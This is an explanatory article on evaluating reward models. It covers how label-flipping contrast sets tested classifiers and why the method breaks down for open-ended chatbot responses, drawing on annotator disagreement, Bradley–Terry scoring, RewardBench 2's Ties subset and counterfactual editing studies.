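# Why label-flipping minimal edits break down for open-ended generated responses

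## How minimal edits test a classifier, and what a reward model does

A minimal edit is a small change to a text, meant to alter one thing and leave the rest as it was. Researchers in natural language processing use minimal edits to test classifiers, models that sort texts into a fixed set of categories. They take a text with a known category, change a few words so that it belongs in a different one, and check whether the classifier's answer changes too. The method takes little effort, and it has exposed weaknesses in models that did very well on ordinary test data.

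A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that should track human preference. Developers use the score to train chatbots and to filter their output. Although a reward model evaluates text, as a classifier does, the minimal-edit test mostly does not apply to it in its original form. The test depends on conditions that classifiers meet so easily that nobody had much reason to state them.

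### A film review and its contrast set

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a negative film review whose writer went in with high hopes, was "extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end". The researchers made the review positive by changing only "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". This changed the gold label, the answer that a test treats as correct for an item. A classifier that tracks sentiment should therefore change its answer. One that relies on something else in the text, such as the mention of a bad newspaper review, will probably give the same answer as before.

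More reviews of the ordinary kind would not do the same job, because ordinary test data usually come from the same process as the training data and have the same gaps. Gardner and colleagues point to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in its entailment pairs, which reflects the habits of the people who wrote the sentences and has nothing to do with entailment. A model can learn this pattern in training and use it to score better on the test pairs, since they were written the same way. In DROP, a collection of questions that require reasoning over a paragraph, 2 is the most frequent answer to questions that begin "How many", so a model that cannot count can still get some of them right by answering 2.

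Gardner and colleagues put the remedy in geometric terms. They call the original test item the pivot, x. Let d be a distance between inputs and ε a small radius. The local decision boundary around x is then the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the gold label of x′. In words, it is every input close to the pivot, together with its right answer. (The term more often refers to the surface that separates two categories. Defining it by labelled points instead lets the idea work for text, where no such surface is easy to picture.) A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this local boundary, and its builders typically pick points whose label differs from the pivot's. A model with predictions ŷ passes the contrast set only if

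ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

and its contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets that it passes. A single miss fails the whole set. Neither d nor the method of sampling has a formula in practice: Gardner and colleagues leave both to the judgement of experts, who write something similar to the pivot but different in a way that matters.

The contrast sets covered ten datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension, the order of events in news stories and grammatical parsing. The editors were researchers who knew the data well, usually the people who had made the original dataset. They worked without a model in the loop, because an editor who sees a model's mistakes will drift towards items that suit that model's quirks. For many of the datasets, about a person-week of work produced some 1,000 items, at one to three minutes an edit. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes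 each, because few sentences could take the required change and the annotator then had to redo part of the parse.

Models at or near the state of the art lost up to 25 points on the edited items. Four of the ten results from Gardner and colleagues show the range:

| Dataset and task | Original test items | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews (accuracy) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
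| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions on a passage (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1, a score for overlap with the right answer) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English, attaching prepositional phrases (attachment score) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers answered items from four of the datasets themselves, each answering only items someone else had made. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a reading comprehension dataset where the model's score fell 15.1 points. Difficulty therefore explains a little of the model's drop on some datasets and almost none of it on film reviews.

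Each contrast set in the film-review row pairs one original review with one edited review that has the opposite gold label, so a model that is right on exactly one of them has given the same answer twice. A model that is right on 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edits must be right on both for at least 78.0% of the pairs, and the figure is that low only if the model is never wrong on both. The reported consistency is 77.8%, which matches that minimum to within about one review. Practically every failure was therefore a pair on which the model did not change its answer. The parser had the same problem. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks". In the edited version, which ends "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". With only two reasonable attachments, a consistency of 17.3% means that the parser could hardly ever switch from one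 to the other when the content of the phrase required it.

A high consistency would have proved less than these low ones do, since a contrast set can only reveal failures.

### Adversarial examples, counterfactual data and CheckList

Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. An adversarial example changes the input so that the model's answer changes but the gold label stays the same. In one case from *Dynabench* (2021), a question-answering model goes wrong after someone adds a relevant sentence to the passage, which shows excessive sensitivity. A model that fails a contrast set usually shows excessive invariance, meaning that its output stays the same when the correct answer changes. Both terms come from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which describes them as complementary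 failures of the same classifier.

A claim of excessive invariance needs evidence from people that the edit changed the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) used human labels alone, with no classifier involved, to judge its altered images, and counted an edit as successful only if more than 70% of a panel of labellers agreed on a label that differed from the original.

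Edited pairs can also serve as training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers 65 cents per revision to edit film reviews. They told the workers to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. After checks, they had 2,440 pairs. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 of the originals scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on revised ones, which is about chance. Training on the revised reviews alone gave 91.2% on revised reviews and 58.3% on originals. Training on both gave 87.3% on revised reviews and 83.7% on originals.

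The gain comes from breaking the correlation between labels and words that don't express a verdict. In the original reviews, words like "horror" go with negative labels and words like "romantic" with positive ones, so a linear model gives them heavy weight. Editors who are reversing a verdict have no reason to change these words. When the training set contains both versions of each review, with opposite labels, "horror" appears under both and no longer predicts the label. This combined training set is called counterfactually augmented data.

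Gardner and colleagues had experts make new edits to the same film reviews. They used the same set-up for BERT, a language model from 2018, so that the two groups of editors could be compared. BERT scored 84.2% on the experts' edits. Kaushik and colleagues report 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits for a BERT model trained on 19,000 original reviews. If the two models are as alike as the descriptions suggest, the choice of editors alone changed the score by about four points.

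CheckList, from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), borrows from software testing and covers more than label-flipping. Its minimum functionality tests are batches of simple labelled examples, similar to unit tests. On one batch of negated sentences like "I didn't love the food", Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the time. Invariance tests use edits that should leave the output unchanged. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada, Google's service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. Directional expectation tests specify only which way the output should move. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive, yet Google's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases with additions of this sort.

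Invariance and directional tests do not need a gold label, because the tester only compares the same model's outputs before and after the edit. The tester does have to choose how small a change to ignore, and Ribeiro and colleagues ignored changes of 0.1 or less.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) ran Gardner's contrast sets on the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. They found large gains in consistency on four of the sets, but consistency was high only on film reviews. Even on sentiment, a model can do much worse on edited examples. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), where the label concerns one aspect of the thing under review, reports a model with 87.2% accuracy on the standard test that scored 62.8 on counterfactual pairs. Training on counterfactual data raised its score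 on the pairs to 74.6. Gardner and colleagues had thought automatic label-flipping mostly infeasible, because it requires a model that can already do the task. Five years later, *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini to write 3,000 edited SNLI items, and people checked a tenth of them.

Mathematics suits the method particularly well. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students made small edits to 279 hard competition problems so that the answer changed and the old method of solution stopped working. One problem asks for the chance that three people, picked at random from ten around a table to give presentations, were sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. If the three give their presentations in a set order, and the first must have been sitting next to the second and the second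 next to the third, the answer becomes 1/36. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals and 78% on problems with edits like this one. That model is old now, but the design is still sound because a second annotator could work through each edited problem and confirm the new answer. Researchers can also use both label-changing and label-preserving edits in mathematics. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Gemini typically repeated its original answer less than 10% of the time after an edit to the numbers in a problem, and often more than 95% of the time after a paraphrase.

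### What a reward model is and how developers use it

A request for a poem has no correct answer that a second annotator could confirm. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers train chatbots on such requests. They start with a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In that last step the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions, and each action is a whole response.

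A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response the annotator preferred. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots. The annotators may be people, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). One common method, the subject of *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), is to sample N responses to a prompt, take the best as the preferred response, and take either the worst or a random one of the rest as the rejected response. The two responses in a pair are written separately, without editing one into the other, so they can differ in length, content, wording and tone all at once.

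To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, with scores r(a) and r(b),

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(a) − r(b) is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator picks a, and a margin of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

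The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and no score on the scale separates bad responses from good ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The book also warns that labels may become noisy and expensive if the two responses in a pair are too similar. Minimal edits produce pairs that are as similar as the editor can make them, so preference labels are likely to be worst for these pairs.

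A standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number. That number is the model's only output, so it has to combine whatever the model has learned about accuracy, tone and formatting.

The simplest use of the score is best-of-n. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. The policy does not change. Rejection sampling adds a training step, in which developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses. Lambert says successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

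Reinforcement learning changes the policy more directly, by making responses with high scores more probable. The usual objective, in Lambert's account, is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response generated by the current policy π, and π_ref is the policy before this training. KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the current policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies behave identically. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves the optimiser less room to raise the score.

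### Five things the classifier test takes for granted

The test on the film review depended on five conditions: the edited review had a known correct label, the model's output could flip, the edit changed only one thing, the neighbourhood around the pivot represented the inputs of interest, and nobody had chosen the inputs to exploit the model.

For film reviews, treating the label as known requires little assumption, because researchers who had not written the edits recovered the intended label about 94% of the time. Preference data are less certain. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are not ground truth in the way that the labels in a mathematical dataset are, and two reasonable annotators may disagree about the same pair.

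A classifier's prediction can flip because the classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels. A sentiment classifier has two or three, and if an edit changes the gold label, a correct model must change its prediction to match. A reward model returns a real number. Almost any edit will change that number by some amount, and the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't set a threshold for counting the change as a flip.

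Whether an edit changes only one thing depends a good deal on the length of the text. Swapping two adjectives in a three-sentence review comes close to changing one thing, but chatbot responses are often much longer than a film review. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers with identical instructions and measured how far the positions of their changes overlapped. The overlap averaged 25.5%, with 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 16.2% for the longest ones. Both workers were reversing the same verdict, but they mostly changed different words to do it. BERT could also distinguish original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so the edits changed more than the sentiment.

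Gardner and colleagues drew their pivots from existing test sets, since they reasonably wanted a test of film-review sentiment to stay close to real film reviews. A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, and training changes what the policy writes. This change can be large, which is why the objective includes a KL term to limit it. Pivots collected before training may therefore differ greatly from the responses the reward model later has to score.

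The last condition held because Gardner's editors deliberately kept models out of the editing process, and film reviewers don't usually try to trick a classifier. Best-of-n sampling breaks the condition even when no one intends harm. Among thirty responses of equal quality, it keeps the one with the highest score, which is the one the reward model overrates most.

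## When a response has no single correct label

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were about rivers or, less often, weavers. Changing a few words could turn one kind into the other. An edit of that size reversed the verdict in the film review, but here it replaces one acceptable metaphor with another, and nobody could say which version a reward model should score higher.

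The closest thing to a gold label for a reward model is a record of which of two responses is better. An edited response can lack such a label because it is as good as the original, because people disagree about which is better, or because the same person would choose differently on another day. The distinction matters because adding annotators can average out one person's inconsistency but can't determine which of two equally good poems is better.

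### Equal quality and divided opinion

Jiang and colleagues built a dataset called Infinity-Chat from short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4. GPT-4o then sorted the queries by whether they allow one valid response or several. It classed 26,070 of them, about three-quarters, as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended. Creative writing made up 58% of the open-ended queries.

Preference datasets often have only about three annotators per item, too few to show how opinion divides. Jiang and colleagues used 25. For each of 50 prompts, they had 15 responses rated on a five-point scale and 10 pairs of responses compared, which gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Annotators often disagreed about which response in a pair was better, and for some pairs the votes spread almost evenly over all the options. The competing responses often had similar average ratings.

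The researchers then compared the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models that ranked near the top of an earlier benchmark. The correlation fell substantially when they kept only responses of similar quality, and also when they kept only the responses people disagreed about most. Some of this drop would happen with any model, because correlation shrinks when one set of numbers barely varies, and responses of similar quality have similar human ratings by construction. The result does show that a reward model's ranking of such responses is a less reliable guide to what people think of them, but not that the models have some special weakness there.

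The pairwise data also show how easily equal quality and divided opinion get mixed up. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement about a pair as

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the tie votes) / all votes

If 13 people prefer one response and 12 the other, the result is 0.48. If all 25 call the pair a tie, it is 0.50, the highest possible value, although everyone agrees. A single reward score has the same limitation. At best, it gives a margin near zero in either case. That is a fair summary when everyone is indifferent, but it hides a split between two groups who may both feel strongly.

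### The same person on another day

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested on a small scale whether annotators would repeat their answers, which *Artificial Hivemind* did not. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where one response drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

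Agreement was 73.9% on the 46 comparisons where the participant had first called one response "much" better, and 58.6% on the 29 where they had called it "slightly" better. With so few comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers still thought the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on clear ones. That was sensible for their purpose, but a minimal edit usually makes a response only slightly better or worse, so the same rule would remove many of the pairs in a test built from such edits.

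Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some annotations don't express a preference at all. They borrow the idea of a non-attitude from survey research, where people without an opinion may still answer because someone has asked them to. A 1964 study by Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other annotations express real preferences, but ones that people construct on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind first.

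Their evidence includes 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In each case, one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

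The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to these 44 inconsistent cases, not to preference data generally. The classification also relies on the researchers' view of which content gives people something to have a preference about. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the item. They offer this as evidence against the simpler explanation that the annotators weren't paying attention.

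The effect of wording matters most for edited tests, because an edit always changes the wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across 281 comparisons in which the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. A change in someone's rating after an edit may therefore have nothing to do with the quality the editor meant to alter.

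Annotation errors did not cancel out in PluriHarms, although defenders of ordinary preference data can argue that they do when there are enough annotations. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unclear whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

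### The effect on a contrast set

Since a single miss fails a whole contrast set, errors in the labels multiply. Suppose that each recorded label matches the majority view with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. A model that always predicts the majority view then passes a four-item contrast set with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

A model that predicts majority opinion perfectly fails three sets out of four. With the 94% recovery rate for film-review labels, the same calculation gives a pass rate of 78%.

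Bad labels also make it hard to tell models apart. With perfect labels, a weaker model that predicts the majority view 80% of the time would pass 41% of the sets and the ideal model would pass all of them, a gap of 59 points. With labels that are right 70% of the time, the weaker model matches the recorded label on 62% of items (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and passes 15% of the sets. The ideal model passes 24%, so the gap shrinks to 9 points. Random guessing would pass 6%.

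The repeat judgements suggest that 0.7 is not too pessimistic. If a person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with probability q each time, two reports agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 68.0% implies that q is 0.80, and the 58.6% for slight preferences implies about 0.71. These figures reflect only a person's own inconsistency, not disagreement between people. However, assuming that errors are independent may make the estimated pass rate for contrast sets too low. Items in a set share a pivot and perhaps an annotator, so their errors may coincide. In the extreme case, the ideal model would pass 70% of the sets.

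Ordinary accuracy scores have a milder form of the problem. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.56% of human preference labels. How often it predicted the majority view depends on how often those labels match that view, which the accuracy score doesn't measure. If the labels match it 70% of the time, the model predicted the majority view about 91% of the time. If they match it 80% of the time, the figure is about 78%.

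More annotators help when opinion leans clearly one way, but not when two responses are equally good, because then there is no majority to find. If 70% of people prefer one response, a vote of three picks the majority's choice 78% of the time, and a vote of 25 does so 98% of the time. The ideal model's pass rate on four items rises to 38% with three annotators and 93% with 25. But if people split 55 to 45, even 25 annotators find the majority only about 69% of the time, and the pass rate drops to 23%.

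### Predicting how many people prefer a response

One repair is to have the judge estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer response B to response A, instead of picking a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this in *Judging with Confidence*. The correct answer is then 0.5 when people are evenly split and 0.8 when 80% prefer B.

Such a model can learn from single votes. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. The training reward is

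1 − (p − y)²

Suppose 70% of people prefer B. A judge that always answers 1 scores 0.70 on average, one that answers 0.5 scores 0.75, and one that answers 0.7 scores 0.79, which is the maximum. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true share, although no single vote shows it.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of using 50,000 annotations. One group of models learned by imitation from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. The other learned by reinforcement from 50,000 prompts with one vote each, and did better. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error against the target shares was 0.0972 with ten votes per prompt and 0.0764 with one. The untrained model's stated confidence had an error of 0.1255. Training with single votes also increased how often the judge's verdict stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped, from 73% to 89% of cases.

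Li and colleagues generated those votes by telling Gemini-2.5-Flash to adopt randomly chosen personas. The target was therefore the spread of opinion in one model's imitation of a population, which may be quite unlike the spread among real people. They also tested the trained Gemma judge on human labels, where it agreed with the annotators 73.17% of the time, compared with 66.47% for GPT-4. But that test used the majority vote of three annotators per item, so each item again had a single label.

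An edited test could directly use the share of people who prefer a response. If an edit reduces that share from 70% to 40%, a good judge's probability should fall by about as much. However, measuring the change takes many annotators. With 25 for each version and opinion near an even split, the standard error of the difference is 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 200 per version. That is feasible for a few important edits, but hardly for the 1,000 or so items that researchers could once write in a week. A probability of 0.5 also doesn't distinguish indifference from an even split, unless annotators can report ties separately.

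### Tied answers in RewardBench 2

When several answers are correct, a test can check that the reward model treats them as a group. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a subset called Ties with 102 such questions. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. The researchers wrote the questions and checked the answers by hand, with some help from AI models.

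The score for the subset is a weighted combination of two conditions:

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong answer.
2. The margin between correct and wrong answers must exceed the margin between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

Suppose a reward model gives red 3.1, green 2.6, violet 1.9 and the wrong answer, brown, 1.2. Every correct answer scores higher than brown, so the model meets the first condition. It fails the second because violet, the lowest-scoring correct answer, is only 0.7 above brown but 1.2 below red. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that 77% of people would prefer red to violet, though the choice between them is arbitrary, and only 67% would prefer violet to brown.

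The second condition matters in training because a policy that optimises these scores has more to gain by replacing violet with red than by replacing brown with violet. Malik and colleagues want the policy to have a stronger incentive to be correct than to give the same correct answer every time. Jiang and colleagues raise a similar concern about open-ended writing. They argue that reward models give different scores to responses people like equally, and so train policies to favour one of them.

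Neither condition requires equal scores, since that would be unrealistic. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests models that score research ideas, found that reward models with decimal outputs rarely give exact ties, while judges limited to whole-number ratings often tie in more than 40–60% of cases. The Ties conditions also don't depend on a model's scale. Doubling every score changes neither result, so testers can compare models whose raw scores mean different things.

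In Malik and colleagues' published table, the reward model with the highest overall average scored 81.2 on Ties, while a judge model had the best Ties score, 90.6. Training data made a large difference for reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which scored 62.4 after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after training on another, and 87.6 after training on both. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), a written list of criteria raised Qwen3-32B's Ties score from 56.86% to 82.35%.

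Even so, evaluators who adopt the benchmark sometimes omit this subset. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) excludes it because its protocol differs, and counts any tie for first place on the remaining questions as an error. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, also report results only for the other five subsets, although their subject is open-ended evaluation. They found that writing new criteria for each query often made judges less accurate. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 57.04% to 50.63% when it used criteria it had generated itself. The gain in *Auto-Rubric* may therefore depend on how the criteria are made.

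The Ties subset solves the problem of equally good answers only for questions whose correct answers can be listed, such as naming a color of the rainbow, where violet is correct and brown is not. A request for a poem has no clear boundary between correct and incorrect responses, and two acceptable poems may still differ enough in quality that a reward model should score them far apart.

### Keeping only edits with a checkable error

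A test builder can also avoid the problem by using only edits that introduce a verifiable error. If the original response gives the right year for a battle and the edited version gives the wrong one, the original is better in that respect, whatever the annotators' tastes.

The rest of *RewardBench 2* follows this principle, mostly without minimal edits. Malik and colleagues avoided human preference labels because those labels turn subjective choices into targets for optimisation. Each question outside the Ties subset has one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

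| Subset | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | How the builders checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then a person |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | A vote among model answers, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses when it should do the opposite | A language model with written criteria, then a person |
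| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | People checked the method but not every item |

Labeling the instruction-following subset cleanly takes care, because it isn't obvious whether a good essay that breaks a rule should rank above a poor essay that follows it. The subset therefore uses four responses from the same model for each prompt, to keep general quality about equal, and leaves out rules that made the writing much worse.

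The safety subset excludes subjective questions, underspecified requests and some other categories where people disagree about what a model should do, but it still contains judgement calls. One prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the labelled correct response is a refusal, though many reasonable people would prefer the guide.

Errors planted on purpose can also be a weaker test than natural ones. For factual questions, Malik and colleagues compared wrong answers models produced naturally with wrong answers from models told to include subtle mistakes. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A reward model that catches an editor's planted errors may therefore miss more of the mistakes a policy makes by itself.

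The larger problem with testing only for checkable errors is coverage. Open-ended responses can contain such errors. For example, 23.6% of the open-ended queries in Infinity-Chat ask for an explanation of a concept, and such an explanation can be plainly false. But the test never examines the choice between two responses that are both free of checkable errors, a choice that best-of-n sampling of poems or product descriptions constantly requires. It also tends to leave out responses of similar quality, on which the reward models in Jiang and colleagues' study tracked human opinion least well.

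### Disputed labels in classification

Classification tasks can also lack a single correct label. Research on human label variation studies cases where annotators have good reasons to disagree about a category. Li and colleagues cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 2019 work on disagreement about textual inferences, and a 2020 paper by Nie and colleagues on collective opinion in the same task, as evidence that human judgement is a distribution over labels. Both works study the task in SNLI, whose gold labels helped to motivate contrast sets. On this view, the label-flipping test always relied on the convenient but false assumption that each example has one correct label, and researchers noticed this only when they turned to chatbots.

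The objection is right about disagreement and instability, which are matters of degree and have similar fixes in both kinds of task. A contrast set for entailment would also be more informative if it recorded how many people chose each label.

The difference in degree still matters in practice. Researchers recovered a colleague's intended label for an edited film review far more often than participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices from three days earlier. The two rates measure different things, but the gap is large. An editor of film reviews can also discard doubtful cases and still cover most of the task, because it is easy to write a review that clearly praises or condemns a film.

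A single correct label is harder to create when responses are equally good than when an example is ambiguous. People may be unsure whether one sentence entails another, but the categories exclude each other, and an editor can usually settle the label by adding a few words. Two good metaphors have no such ambiguity to resolve. An editor can create a label by making one of them worse, but the test then compares a good metaphor with a damaged one instead of comparing two good ones.

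## What counts as a flip when the model gives a score

A reward model outputs a score, so it has no label to flip. Even when everyone agrees that an edit has made a response worse, the score only goes down, and the tester needs a rule for when a lower score counts as a flip.

### The rival response sets the boundary

A sentiment classifier also computes a number. It might give a film review a 70% chance of being positive, and an edit that lowers this to 40% changes the prediction because the boundary is 50%. That boundary is meaningful because training on labelled reviews pushes the scores of positive reviews above it and those of negative reviews below it. Training a reward model sets no such boundary, so there is one only when someone picks a second response to compare with the first.

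Suppose an edit lowers a response's score from 2.0 to 1.5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each margin into the share of people predicted to prefer that response to its rival:

| Rival's score | Margin before and after | Predicted share before and after | Preference flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2, then −0.3 | 55%, then 43% | Yes |
| 1.0 | 1.0, then 0.5 | 73%, then 62% | No |
| 3.0 | −1.0, then −1.5 | 27%, then 18% | No |

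The margin falls by 0.5 every time, and in the first two rows even the predicted shares fall by nearly the same amount. Yet only the rival at 1.8 produces a flip. An edit that moves a score from s to s′ flips the preference only against rivals whose scores lie between the two, so

flip rate = share of rivals with scores between s and s′

This edit flips the preference 12.5% of the time if the rivals' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and 25% of the time if they are spread evenly from 1 to 3. A tester can therefore double the flip rate by choosing rivals with closer scores, without changing the edit or the model.

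Flips still matter because best-of-n sampling returns a different response only if the top-ranked response changes. An edit that never causes such a flip has no effect on the user. This is a reason to use rival responses that the policy would produce, and to report the change in margin along with the flip.

### Counterfactuals and semifactuals

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, define a flip by comparing two responses to the same prompt. They call the response with the higher reward score "chosen" and the other "rejected", although in preference datasets these words usually refer to a person's choice. They then edit one response and leave the other unchanged. An edited chosen response is a counterfactual if it scores below the original rejected response, and an edited rejected response is a counterfactual if it scores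 above the original chosen one. An edited response that doesn't cause a flip is a semifactual.

In their example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The chosen response is to revise bonding types and practise with a friend, and the rejected one is a vague suggestion to read a book. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" makes the chosen response less helpful and lowers its score, but it still scores higher than the rejected response, so the edited version is a semifactual. Changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" lowers the score below that of the rejected response, which makes the edited version a counterfactual.

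To produce such edits automatically, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues use 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, relevance, harmlessness, neutrality and verbosity. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the prompt, both responses and their scores, and picks out the words in one response that bear on each attribute.
2. For each attribute separately, GPT-4o rewrites the response around those words. It makes a chosen response worse and a rejected response better.
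3. The reward model scores all 30 edited responses, 15 for each original.
4. The researchers compare each score with that of the unedited rival, and sort the edited responses into counterfactuals and semifactuals.

They compared this with two other ways of editing. One was Polyjuice, a tool from 2021 that uses a fine-tuned GPT-2 to generate counterfactuals for classifiers. The other simply asked GPT-4o for random rewrites. The test data were 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. Responses in the two branches of HH-RLHF, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, are usually a sentence or a few. Those in HelpSteer2 run to about 800 words. The table gives the share of comparisons in which at least one edited version caused a flip:

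| Dataset | Editing method | Editing the chosen response | Editing the rejected response | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | Attributes | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| | Polyjuice | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | Random rewriting | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | Attributes | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| | Polyjuice | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| | Random rewriting | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| HelpSteer2 | Attributes | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
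| | Random rewriting | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These figures measure how well each editing method finds flips, not how good the reward models are. The standard is also lenient, since a comparison counts as flipped if just one of 15 attempts succeeds. On HelpSteer2, in 61% of comparisons, none of the 15 improved versions scored higher than the chosen response.

### Worsening a good answer and improving a bad one

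The two methods that edited without a target easily pushed the chosen response below the rejected one, but they seldom raised the rejected response above the chosen one. Random changes are much more likely to damage a good answer than to repair a bad one. By contrast, the sentiment of a film review is equally easy to change in either direction, since replacing "tolerant" with "amused" makes the review more positive and the reverse makes it less so. Making a weak 800-word answer better than a strong rival may take new facts or a new structure, which a few changed words can't supply.

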